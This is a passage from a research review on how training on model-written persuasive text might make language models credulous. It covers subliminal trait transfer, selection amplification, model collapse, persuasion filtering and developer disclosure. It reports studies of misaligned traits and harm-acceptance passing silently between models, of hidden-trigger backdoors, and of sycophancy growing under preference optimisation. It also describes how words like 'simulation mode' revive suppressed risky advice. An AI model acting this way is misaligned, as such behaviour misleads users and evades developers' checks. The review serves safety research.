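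Cloud and colleagues also passed on misaligned behaviour, and used code and written reasoning as training data. Ordinary prose can pass on traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model that favoured a certain animal to paraphrase texts without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and could raise it even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal. This experiment is closer to the fundraising developer's situation, since the appeals are also prose. If the model that writes them has an unwanted trait, checking what the appeals say may not reveal it.

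### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved that when teacher and student start from the same parameters, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher can't move the student away from it, whatever the data. A simplified case shows why. Let the teacher's trait come from a small change $\Delta_T$ to the shared starting parameters. On any input, this shifts the teacher's output by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its own parameters change by

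$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's parameters never move against the teacher's change, whether the input is a number sequence, a recipe or a donation letter. A student that starts from different parameters has a different $J$, so the expression is no longer a square and the step can go with or against the teacher's change. The proof sets no minimum for the effect, and real training takes many steps, so we can't use it to predict how much of a trait will pass to the student.

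Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside the models. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They calculated one for each teacher by comparing its activity on number prompts with and without the special instruction:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average of } \big[\,h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\,\big]$$

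Here $h$ is the internal activity and $x$ is a number prompt. An instruction to love cats shifts this activity even while the model is writing numbers, and the shift slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift because it helps predict those numbers. When someone later asks the student about animals, the shift makes it more likely to mention cats.

Several tests support this account. The change in the student's activity lined up closely with the teacher's vector. Undoing the student's change in that direction removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour, and removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The vectors also helped predict which traits would transfer. Among 16 animals, the more a vector changed the original model's stated preferences, the better the preference for that animal tended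 to transfer (a correlation of 0.75). Four vectors had no effect on the original model, and preferences for those four animals did not transfer.

The same account explains why transfer usually requires a shared base model. Adding a model's own vector made it better at predicting the number sequences it had generated under the trait's influence, but adding a vector from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's sequences. The signal seems to depend more on details of one network than on meaning hidden in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this view, finding that adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

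Using a different base model may not fully prevent a trait from passing between models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural-language data passed a trait between different kinds of model. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that number sequences are poor at this because different models represent them differently. Developers also often use the same base for both models, for example when they fine-tune a pretrained model on text from its own chat version.

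### How reliable the effect is

Replications have confirmed subliminal learning, but its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals, and traits transferred better through number sequences than through chess moves. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, including those whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs and tigers.

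The training method matters at least as much. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The "rank" limits how complex the change can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The students mentioned them in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

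Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, but they treat the low rank as part of the mechanism, not as an artefact. Either way, pretraining changes all of a model's parameters, so the appeals in the donor example may not pass on traits in this way if they enter training as pretraining documents. The evidence doesn't fully settle this for commercial models, because some of the most reliable results in the original research came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

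How often an inherited trait appears can also depend on the system prompt, a short standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In the wolf experiment, the rank-32 student trained with Qwen's default system prompt. It mentioned wolves at a rate of 50.4% with that prompt and 12.9% without it. A developer could therefore miss an inherited trait by testing a model under different instructions from those used in training.

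A student may also inherit a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one favourite from a set of 30 colours, cities and animals, then measured how much more likely the student became to answer with each of the 30. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own favourite. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could make the student's probability of answering "green" rise more than its probability of answering "emerald".

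A student model can become more likely to name something its teacher dislikes. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students whose teachers hated the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students whose teachers loved it. But the first group still gave "crimson" a higher probability than the original model did. Training may therefore pass on an association with the topic as well as the teacher's attitude towards it.

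Changing the training process may reduce this transfer. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, strong at first and then gradually relaxed. When students trained on number sequences, the penalty cut the average gain in the probability of the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. When they trained on worked maths problems, it cut the gain from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement in maths. But the penalty is a form of regularisation, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that regularisation can strengthen the transfer, so it isn't yet a dependable defence.

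### Could credulity pass the same way?

No known experiment has tested whether one model can pass persuadability on to another. Researchers have mostly tested preferences, which are easy to measure with a single question. The closest results concern willingness to go along with harmful requests.

*Imprinting* (2026) compared students that had learned ordinary tasks from three versions of a teacher: one more inclined to avoid harm, one more inclined to accept it, and one unaltered. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, all three student models scored lowest on harm avoidance after learning from the harm-accepting version, highest after learning from the harm-avoiding version, and in between after learning from the unaltered one. The comparison with the unaltered teacher is important because Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals whoever wrote the data. The teacher's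 disposition also passed to students through on-policy distillation, even though the teacher writes none of the training text in that method.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used steering to alter two teacher models, trained student models on harmless data from them, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests. Up to 61% of the change in the teacher's behaviour appeared in the Qwen students, and about 25% to 32% in the Llama students once the steering was strong enough. According to Vo and colleagues, König's team removed garbled replies from the training data but didn't filter out signs of the trait, so the students may have learned some of it from those signs.

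Credulity might transfer poorly because it appears only when someone tries to persuade the model, whereas a favourite animal can influence the model's activity all the time. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that almost always refused requests when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' sampled outputs inherited little of this behaviour, while students that learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities could inherit much more. Credulity could follow the same pattern, unless it comes from a general agreeableness that also affects the model when nobody is arguing with it.

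Steering offers a first test that takes little compute. Researchers could instruct a model to believe whatever people tell it, calculate the resulting steering vector, and add it to the original model. If the model didn't then give in to unsound arguments more often than before, the results of Blank and colleagues suggest that credulity wouldn't transfer to students. If it did, the next step would be to train some students on filtered numbers or paraphrases from the credulous teacher, and others on data from an unaltered teacher.

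The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B from the negotiation game could serve as the teacher. If training a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on its number sequences made the copy generous, that would be strong evidence for the inheritance hypothesis. Researchers should also test how the students respond to sound arguments and measure related traits such as agreeableness, since cross-trait transfer could make the students compliant in general without affecting how they judge evidence.

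### A trait passed down ten generations

A trait that survives one round of training could fade, persist or grow over more rounds. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on filtered numbers generated by each. They repeated this for ten generations of students, each trained on numbers from the one before.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did. The trait faded more slowly on an internal measure, where the tenth generation still had about 58% of the teachers' shift. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the internal measure remained positive on every prompt.

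These chains show that a trait can last, but not how often it does. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the number filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in their random starting conditions, the share of output that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Nothing in the process favoured outputs with a stronger owl signal, so the trait had no obvious way to grow. In real training loops, however, people or models often choose which outputs to keep.

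### How selection amplifies a style

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's outputs is written in a persuasive style, and each persuasive text is $w$ times as likely to be kept for training as a plain one. For every $wp$ persuasive texts kept, there are $1-p$ plain ones. If the next model reproduces the mixture exactly, its share is

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

Dividing this share by the share of plain text gives the odds of a persuasive text, which selection multiplies by $w$ in every round:

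$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = w \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 10% of the texts are persuasive at first, the odds are 1 to 9. With $w = 1.5$, five rounds multiply the odds by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, and the persuasive share rises to about 46%.

The result changes if half of each round's training data is human writing in which the persuasive share stays at 10%. The new share is then the average of 10% and the selected share:

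$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1.5p}{1 + 0.5p}$$

Setting $p' = p$ gives $p^2 + 0.45p - 0.1 = 0$, whose positive solution is about 0.163. The share rises at first and then settles near 16%.

| Round | Selected model output only | Half human text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 15.6% |
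| Long run | 100% | 16.3% |

The amount of human text makes a large difference. When persuasive text is rare, selection multiplies its share by about $w$, and mixing in a share $h$ of human text then scales that share by $1-h$. If $(1-h)w$ is below 1, the persuasive share stays fairly close to the human level. For $w = 1.5$, this requires more than a third of the data to be human. If only a tenth were human, the persuasive share would settle near 74%.

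These figures illustrate a change in output style, not in resistance to persuasion. The example also assumes that the selectors' tastes never change and that each model copies its data perfectly.

The two-style formula above is a special case of one that Ferbach and colleagues introduced in 2024 and that Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) use in *The Alignment Game*. In the general formula, a selector draws a pool of $K$ outputs and picks one, with better-liked outputs more likely to be picked. The two-style formula applies when $K$ is very large. If the selector compares only two texts at a time, it picks a persuasive text with $w = 1.5$ over a plain one 60% of the time, and selection has less effect because many pairs contain two texts of the same style. The persuasive share would then reach only about 22% after five rounds.

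Falahati and colleagues study what happens when a model's owner and the public take turns selecting output. The owner chooses what the next model learns from, and the public then chooses which of that model's outputs to share and preserve. If both have the same favourites, everything else disappears at an exponential rate. If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. If they have no favourites in common, the public can only choose among what remains after the owner's selection.

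In the donor example, if the developer and users both liked moving stories best, the model would end up writing little else. A developer who firmly preferred plain, checkable writing could prevent this even if users wanted something more emotional. The theory describes an extreme case because it assumes fixed preferences, perfect copying and a share of original training data that eventually shrinks to zero.

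### What happened in real training loops

Earlier experiments showed that models' biases can grow when they train on their own output. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on political articles it had written, and its political bias increased. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on their own output came to favour their own writing more.

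Roe and colleagues tested newer and larger models and found that traits rarely grew stronger under ordinary fine-tuning. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, mystical cheerfulness, superstitious optimism and a low opinion of humanity. In each cycle, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

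Most traits stayed level or faded. When the models trained on plain documents, a trait was amplified in 12 of 270 runs, and small changes in the training data could prevent this. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of the trait, but almost vanished when there were 26. When a trait did grow, the writing usually got worse, and one model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

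Sycophancy is the trait closest to persuadability, and its growth was somewhat easier to reproduce. In one setting where sycophancy had grown, it grew again in five of ten repeats that started with the same sycophantic model, but in none of the ten that also retrained that model. The scores measure how sycophantic the replies sounded to a judge, not whether the models would abandon a correct answer under pressure.

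Preference optimisation gave a different result. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's replies as better than the original model's, then continued training the latest model on these pairs. Superstitious optimism and mystical cheerfulness grew steadily across many settings, sometimes to an extreme, and the replies often remained coherent. When they restarted from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. They didn't report this test for sycophancy, though they consider sycophancy a likely candidate for growth because users may consistently prefer agreeable replies.

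The selection formula helps explain the contrast. Fine-tuning on a model's outputs without choosing among them corresponds to $w = 1$, which leaves the share unchanged, and imperfect copying can make a trait fade. Preference optimisation shifts the model in the same direction every round, and these shifts add up when each round continues from the latest model. A developer who repeatedly updates one assistant on users' ratings therefore has more reason to worry than one who trains each new model from the same starting point. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and short conversations, so the balance between these effects could differ at commercial scale.

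### Model collapse and the value of old data

Repeatedly training models on model-written text can also make their output narrower and worse, which researchers call model collapse. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on text from the last. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, trace the damage to errors that build up over generations. Every sample of a model's output misses some rare patterns, so the next model trains without them.

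When each model trains only on the previous model's output, chance alone can eventually reduce the output to one possibility. The probability that a given outcome takes over equals its original share. If 10% of the texts were persuasive and nobody favoured either style, about one chain of models in ten would end with only persuasive text, and the rest would have none. Favouring one style would raise its odds. Without such selection, this collapse could either spread a persuasive style or remove it.

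Models trained on each other's output may become easier to persuade if they lose examples of how to resist persuasion. In most collections of text, moving appeals are probably more common than careful replies that answer them and explain what to check. If rare patterns disappear first, a model could lose those replies while continuing to write fluent appeals. No known experiment has tested this.

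Researchers disagree about how likely collapse is in practice. Xie and Hu report that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, that larger models can be more prone to it, and that it is generally considered irreversible. But many of the worst results come from loops that discard earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that adding synthetic text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, prevents collapse. Roe and colleagues also point to two studies from 2026 in which training a model on its own outputs improved their quality under certain conditions. Developers rarely discard all their human text, so complete collapse looks unlikely, but a gradual loss of rare material is harder to rule out.

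Keeping old data doesn't necessarily stop selection from raising the share of persuasive text. Suppose the fundraising developer keeps the original collection, in which 10% of the text is persuasive, and each round adds a batch of selected model output as large as that original, again with $w = 1.5$. After five rounds, about 17% of the collection is persuasive, not far from the result with half human text. But the original texts then make up a sixth of the data, and the persuasive share keeps rising slowly towards 100%. To hold the style steady, the developer would have to add new human writing as the collection grew, or stop favouring persuasive texts.

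## What data filtering removes and what developers disclose

Developers can't assume that recent web pages contain only human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. AI detectors miss some machine-written text and wrongly flag some human writing, so the researchers used labelled texts and pages from before 2022 to correct for both errors. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

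The estimate counts pages rather than words, and includes human writing that a model only edited. It also doesn't measure how many of the pages try to persuade anyone. But the share was highest among the sites with the fewest important links, which include many small businesses such as roofers and dog walkers. It was 27.5% for those sites, compared with 11.6% for the most central ones. Small businesses mostly write to attract customers, so much of this text is probably promotional. Unless filtering removes it, a developer could therefore train on model-written persuasive text without generating any.

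### What a filtering pipeline removes

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail the data pipeline for Beam, an open model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The web data began as 245 billion pages. Removing exact copies left 97 billion, and a later step removed near-copies. If thousands of persuasive appeals followed one template, deduplication would remove many of them but keep at least one. It wouldn't affect appeals with varied wording.

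Reflection AI used small classifiers to sort web pages into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English and other languages, so that it could filter each group differently. It found that standard quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the technical web pages it had selected. A persuasion filter could similarly work well on most text but remove much of one valuable kind.

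To find better filters, the developers had a judge model score a sample of pages in each group from 0 to 4, following a handwritten prompt. They rated each possible filter by its efficiency:

$$e = \frac{q_{\text{kept}} - q_{\text{all}}}{r}$$

Here $q_{\text{kept}}$ and $q_{\text{all}}$ are the average scores of the kept text and of all the text, and $r$ is the share of tokens removed. A filter that removes a fifth of the tokens and raises the average score from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. The effect on persuasive text depends on the judge's prompt. A judge prompted to rate educational value would probably give a donation letter a low score but might give a high one to a fluent essay with a false conclusion.

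Safety filters are more relevant to this question. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes filters that use lists of blocked websites, keyword matching and handwritten rules. Such filters can also remove harmless text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites a study that linked the filtering of C4, a widely used web dataset, to fewer mentions of groups that face discrimination.

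*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages using models instead of keywords. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of a sample of pages from 0 to 5, with a short reason for each rating. The researchers trained a small classifier on these ratings and gave a 7-billion-parameter model the same scoring instructions. Each page in the full collection received the higher of the two scores. The harms they considered include fraud, deception and disinformation, so the method addresses some manipulative writing. But the scores measure harm rather than persuasion, so an honest, moving appeal would pass, and a fraudulent one that seems honest might too.

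Synthetic text may get less scrutiny than web text. The *K2-Horizon* developers, for example, removed only mechanical faults from their synthetic text. Even a strict content check could miss traits that pass from one model to another through data unrelated to those traits.

The last step is to mix the sources. Code, science and engineering make up 59% of Beam's training tokens, and English web pages make up 35%. Technical text probably contains few emotional appeals, so the mixture may limit a model's exposure to them. But the developers used the English web text about one and a half times on average, which repeats any appeals left after filtering.

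These steps select text by originality, subject, quality and harm, and none directly targets rhetoric or emotion. The proposal by Xing and colleagues to screen posts by engagement comes closer, but it wouldn't work for new appeals. Reflection AI's rule for pretraining data suggests why developers might not adopt a persuasion filter. The company accepts a change to the data if it reliably reduces the computing power needed to predict held-out text and doesn't harm stability or other test results. Under that rule, it would reject a filter whose only benefit was to help the model judge appeals better.

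### How well can models detect persuasive text?

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, built Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 model-written persuasive texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. They started with human texts labelled as persuasive, taken from online news, diplomats' social media posts and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four models paraphrased each text, rewrote it to make the persuasion subtler and again to make it stronger, and wrote a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and both accepted 88.2% of them as accurate, persuasive and faithful to the instructions.

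The same four models then judged whether each text contained persuasion, without any training for the task. Compared with the human originals, their average detection score on the English texts was 0.7% lower for paraphrases, 20.4% lower for subtle rewrites, 5.3% higher for stronger rewrites and 9.8% higher for new texts. The other five languages showed the same pattern. Persuasion is therefore harder to detect when a model is told to be subtle, but not simply because a model wrote the text.

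These are F1 scores, but someone designing a filter needs the rates of missed texts and false alarms separately. Half the texts in each English test were persuasive, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{t + f + 1}$$

where $t$ is the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags and $f$ is the share of non-persuasive texts that it flags. For any one source, such as English news, the non-persuasive texts were the same in every test, so each detector has a single $f$. On the new texts written from news summaries, each detector had almost the same score whichever model had written them. The likely reason is that it flagged practically all of them, which makes $t$ equal to 1 and reveals $f$. The other scores then give the remaining rates.

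| Detector, English news | Non-persuasive texts flagged | Human persuasion caught | Subtle rewrites caught | New texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% | 100% |

On human persuasion, all four detectors have a sensitivity $d'$ of about 1.3, so they differ mainly in how readily they flag a text. Gemini catches more human persuasion than GPT-4.1 Mini because it flags more texts of every kind. On subtle rewrites, $d'$ falls to between 0.2 and 0.8.

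Suppose a developer filters 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 are subtle, manipulative appeals written by a model and 10,000 are sound arguments. At GPT-4.1 Mini's rates, the filter would catch about 620 of the appeals, but it would also remove about 22,500 other documents, including 2,300 of the sound arguments. Less than 3% of the documents removed would be manipulative appeals. At Gemini's rates, the filter would catch about 1,420 appeals and remove about 45,500 other documents, including 4,600 sound arguments.

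The developer could lose many more sound arguments than this. The benchmark counts any claim backed by a reason as persuasion, so even a perfect detector would flag sound arguments. The same calculation suggests that GPT-4.1 Mini flagged about 80% of the Reddit texts labelled non-persuasive, and Gemini about 95%. Many of these texts probably contain arguments too, since they come from a forum for changing minds. If the filter flagged sound arguments at the 80% rate, the developer would lose 8,000 of the 10,000.

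Newer models, or models trained for the task, may do better than these four. Detecting that a model wrote a persuasive text is already easier. Modzelewski and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 196 features of grammar and vocabulary. The classifiers distinguished GPT-4.1 Mini's new texts from human persuasion 97% to 98% of the time, and its paraphrases 74% to 76% of the time. But, as with the detector of market manipulation, whether a model wrote a text is a poor indicator of whether the text is manipulative.

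### Could removing bad examples backfire?

Even an accurate filter might do harm if a model needs examples of manipulation to recognise it. The relevant pretraining experiments removed toxic or dangerous text, not persuasive text, so they are only indirect evidence.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%, the models became better at recognising toxic text. They also wrote more toxic text, at least until the share reached 20%. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 and the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4.

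Once the researchers tried to make the models less toxic, the 4chan model became less toxic than the clean model. Its toxicity score was 16.3 with weak steering, compared with 36.3 for the clean model, and 27.5 with preference optimisation, compared with 38.9. The benefit peaked at about 10% to 15% 4chan text, depending on the method. According to the researchers, more examples gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training could then suppress. Manipulation may be harder to represent, because the same sentence can be honest in one appeal and false in another.

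Maini and colleagues compared several pretraining mixtures for models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining and safety training, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary mathematics problems, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus harmful pages rewritten with context | 33.6% |
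| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worst. The researchers think its training data contained too little unsafe material, but filtering also removed whatever else was on those pages, and the difference was only five points. Adding rewritten pages, refusals and lessons made a larger difference. This agrees with the evidence from fine-tuning that examples of a good response matter more than exposure alone.

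*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes that filtering works better against behavior that depends on precise knowledge. Removing text related to biological threats kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, even when someone later tampered with the model. Filtering seems much less effective against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which need little precise knowledge. Giving in to a moving story is also a tendency, so removing such stories from the training data might not prevent it.

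A model can sometimes learn good behaviour on a subject without early exposure to it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from pretraining data and found that developers could still align the resulting models on medical questions. A model pretrained on few persuasive appeals might likewise learn to check them from later examples.

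A model can also sometimes infer what a filter removed from the text that remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained small models on a fictional world of drugs and their effects. They removed every text that named a drug for causing a given harm, but kept the texts that listed each drug's side effects. The model could still work backward from a side effect to a drug that causes it. When an attacker supplied the first word of an answer, the model gave harmful advice 30.6% of the time. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly eliminated such advice, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Developers who filter persuasive text could face a similar tradeoff. If they removed only fraudulent appeals, a model could still learn the technique from honest ones, but removing all appeals would leave it knowing little about either kind.

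### Marking bad text and unwanted behaviour

Li, Tang and colleagues also tried labeling unsafe text instead of relying on removing it. In both pretraining and fine-tuning, they inserted the label "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of up to about a hundred words. In the fictional world, this reduced the rate of harmful advice to 7.6% and kept accuracy on safe questions at 75.0%.

A repeat of the experiment used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real web text. That model identified 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that saw the verdicts only in fine-tuning. However, 5% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong, compared with 2% for the other model, so part of the gain may come from flagging responses more readily.

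This seems to conflict with experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Mayne and colleagues, in which labels on false documents did little to stop models from believing them. The difference may be that the verdicts follow the text, so learning to predict them trains the model to judge the passage. A developer could try the same with verdicts such as "unsupported claim" or "invented deadline", but would first need a detector that assigns them correctly.

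The timing of safety data may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models given safety data at different points in a 600-billion-token pretraining run. Introducing it earlier caused no obvious loss of ability and may have helped.

Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which marks the behaviour instead of the text. They train a model on bad examples under an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction when they deploy the model. The model tends to learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction rather than as a general habit.

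O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model, before its chat training, for later fine-tuning on risky advice. They added a new token, meant to stand for a quarantine mode, to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model. Then they trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in this mode and normally outside it. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives risky medical, financial or sporting advice, with the new token in the system prompt. They then tested it without the token.

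The table shows how often the models behaved badly in these tests. The comparison model received the same prompts during fine-tuning but had not trained on the documents.

| Model and system prompt in the test | Risky advice | Other bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Inoculated model, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Inoculated model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
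| Inoculated model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Inoculated model, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The method reduced bad behaviour by more than half under an ordinary prompt, and the model still learned harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German. But everyday words similar in meaning to the new token brought much of the bad behaviour back. A fraudulent appeal that described the situation as a simulation could therefore work on an assistant inoculated against giving in to appeals. It isn't clear whether it would, because the researchers put such everyday words only in the system prompt, which a fundraiser normally can't write.

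The results also varied with the model and the amount of training text. The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model, and in a 550-billion-parameter one it reduced other bad behaviour but not risky advice. With the 120-billion-parameter model, 300 million tokens of documents worked better than 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that too many documents may make the examples of bad behaviour stand out more than the statement that they belong to a special mode. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than this method did, reduced other bad behaviour about as much, and needs no extra documents.

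Results were more favourable with reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded models only for dangerous advice, the version trained on the widest range of documents stayed well behaved outside the special mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But when they also rewarded models for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting worked better.

The study tested risky advice, not persuasion. It also assumed that the developer knows which training data contains the bad behaviour. The fundraising developer can identify the appeals easily because they are in a separate file. Identifying appeals scattered through billions of web pages would be much harder.

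### What developers disclose

Not all developers disclose how much synthetic data they use. *K2-Horizon* gives an amount, but the system card for *Claude Fable 5* doesn't. Reflection AI's table of Beam's pretraining data gives exact shares by subject but doesn't separate human-written from machine-written text. None of these figures shows how much of the text was persuasive. A total for deliberately generated text would also leave out machine-written pages that a developer collects from the web.

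On filtering, Reflection AI reports that it removed harmful content and personal data from Beam's pretraining text. Neither category covers persuasion in general.

Beam's safety evaluations have headings for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, child safety and prompt injection, among other subjects. Prompt injection is the closest of these to persuasion. In this kind of attack, text that a model reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. But a model that ignores such instructions might still accept a bad argument.

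Beam's test of harmful requests is closer in form to a test of discernment, because it measures both kinds of error. Averaged over the turns of a conversation, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.1. This $d'$ measures how well Beam distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, not how well it distinguishes good arguments from bad ones.

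A developer may have a persuasion filter or test even if its system card and other public documents don't mention one. Companies keep many details of their training data secret, and a filter for spam or low-quality text might also remove manipulative text without being described as a persuasion filter.

Developers could disclose much more without publishing the data. They could estimate how much of their training text is both model-written and persuasive, and report whether they trained the model to produce that text or only gave it as input. They could also run a short persuasion test before and after each stage of training and publish the results. The first-turn test from the negotiation game would be an easy place to start, though it would have to include requests that the model should accept.
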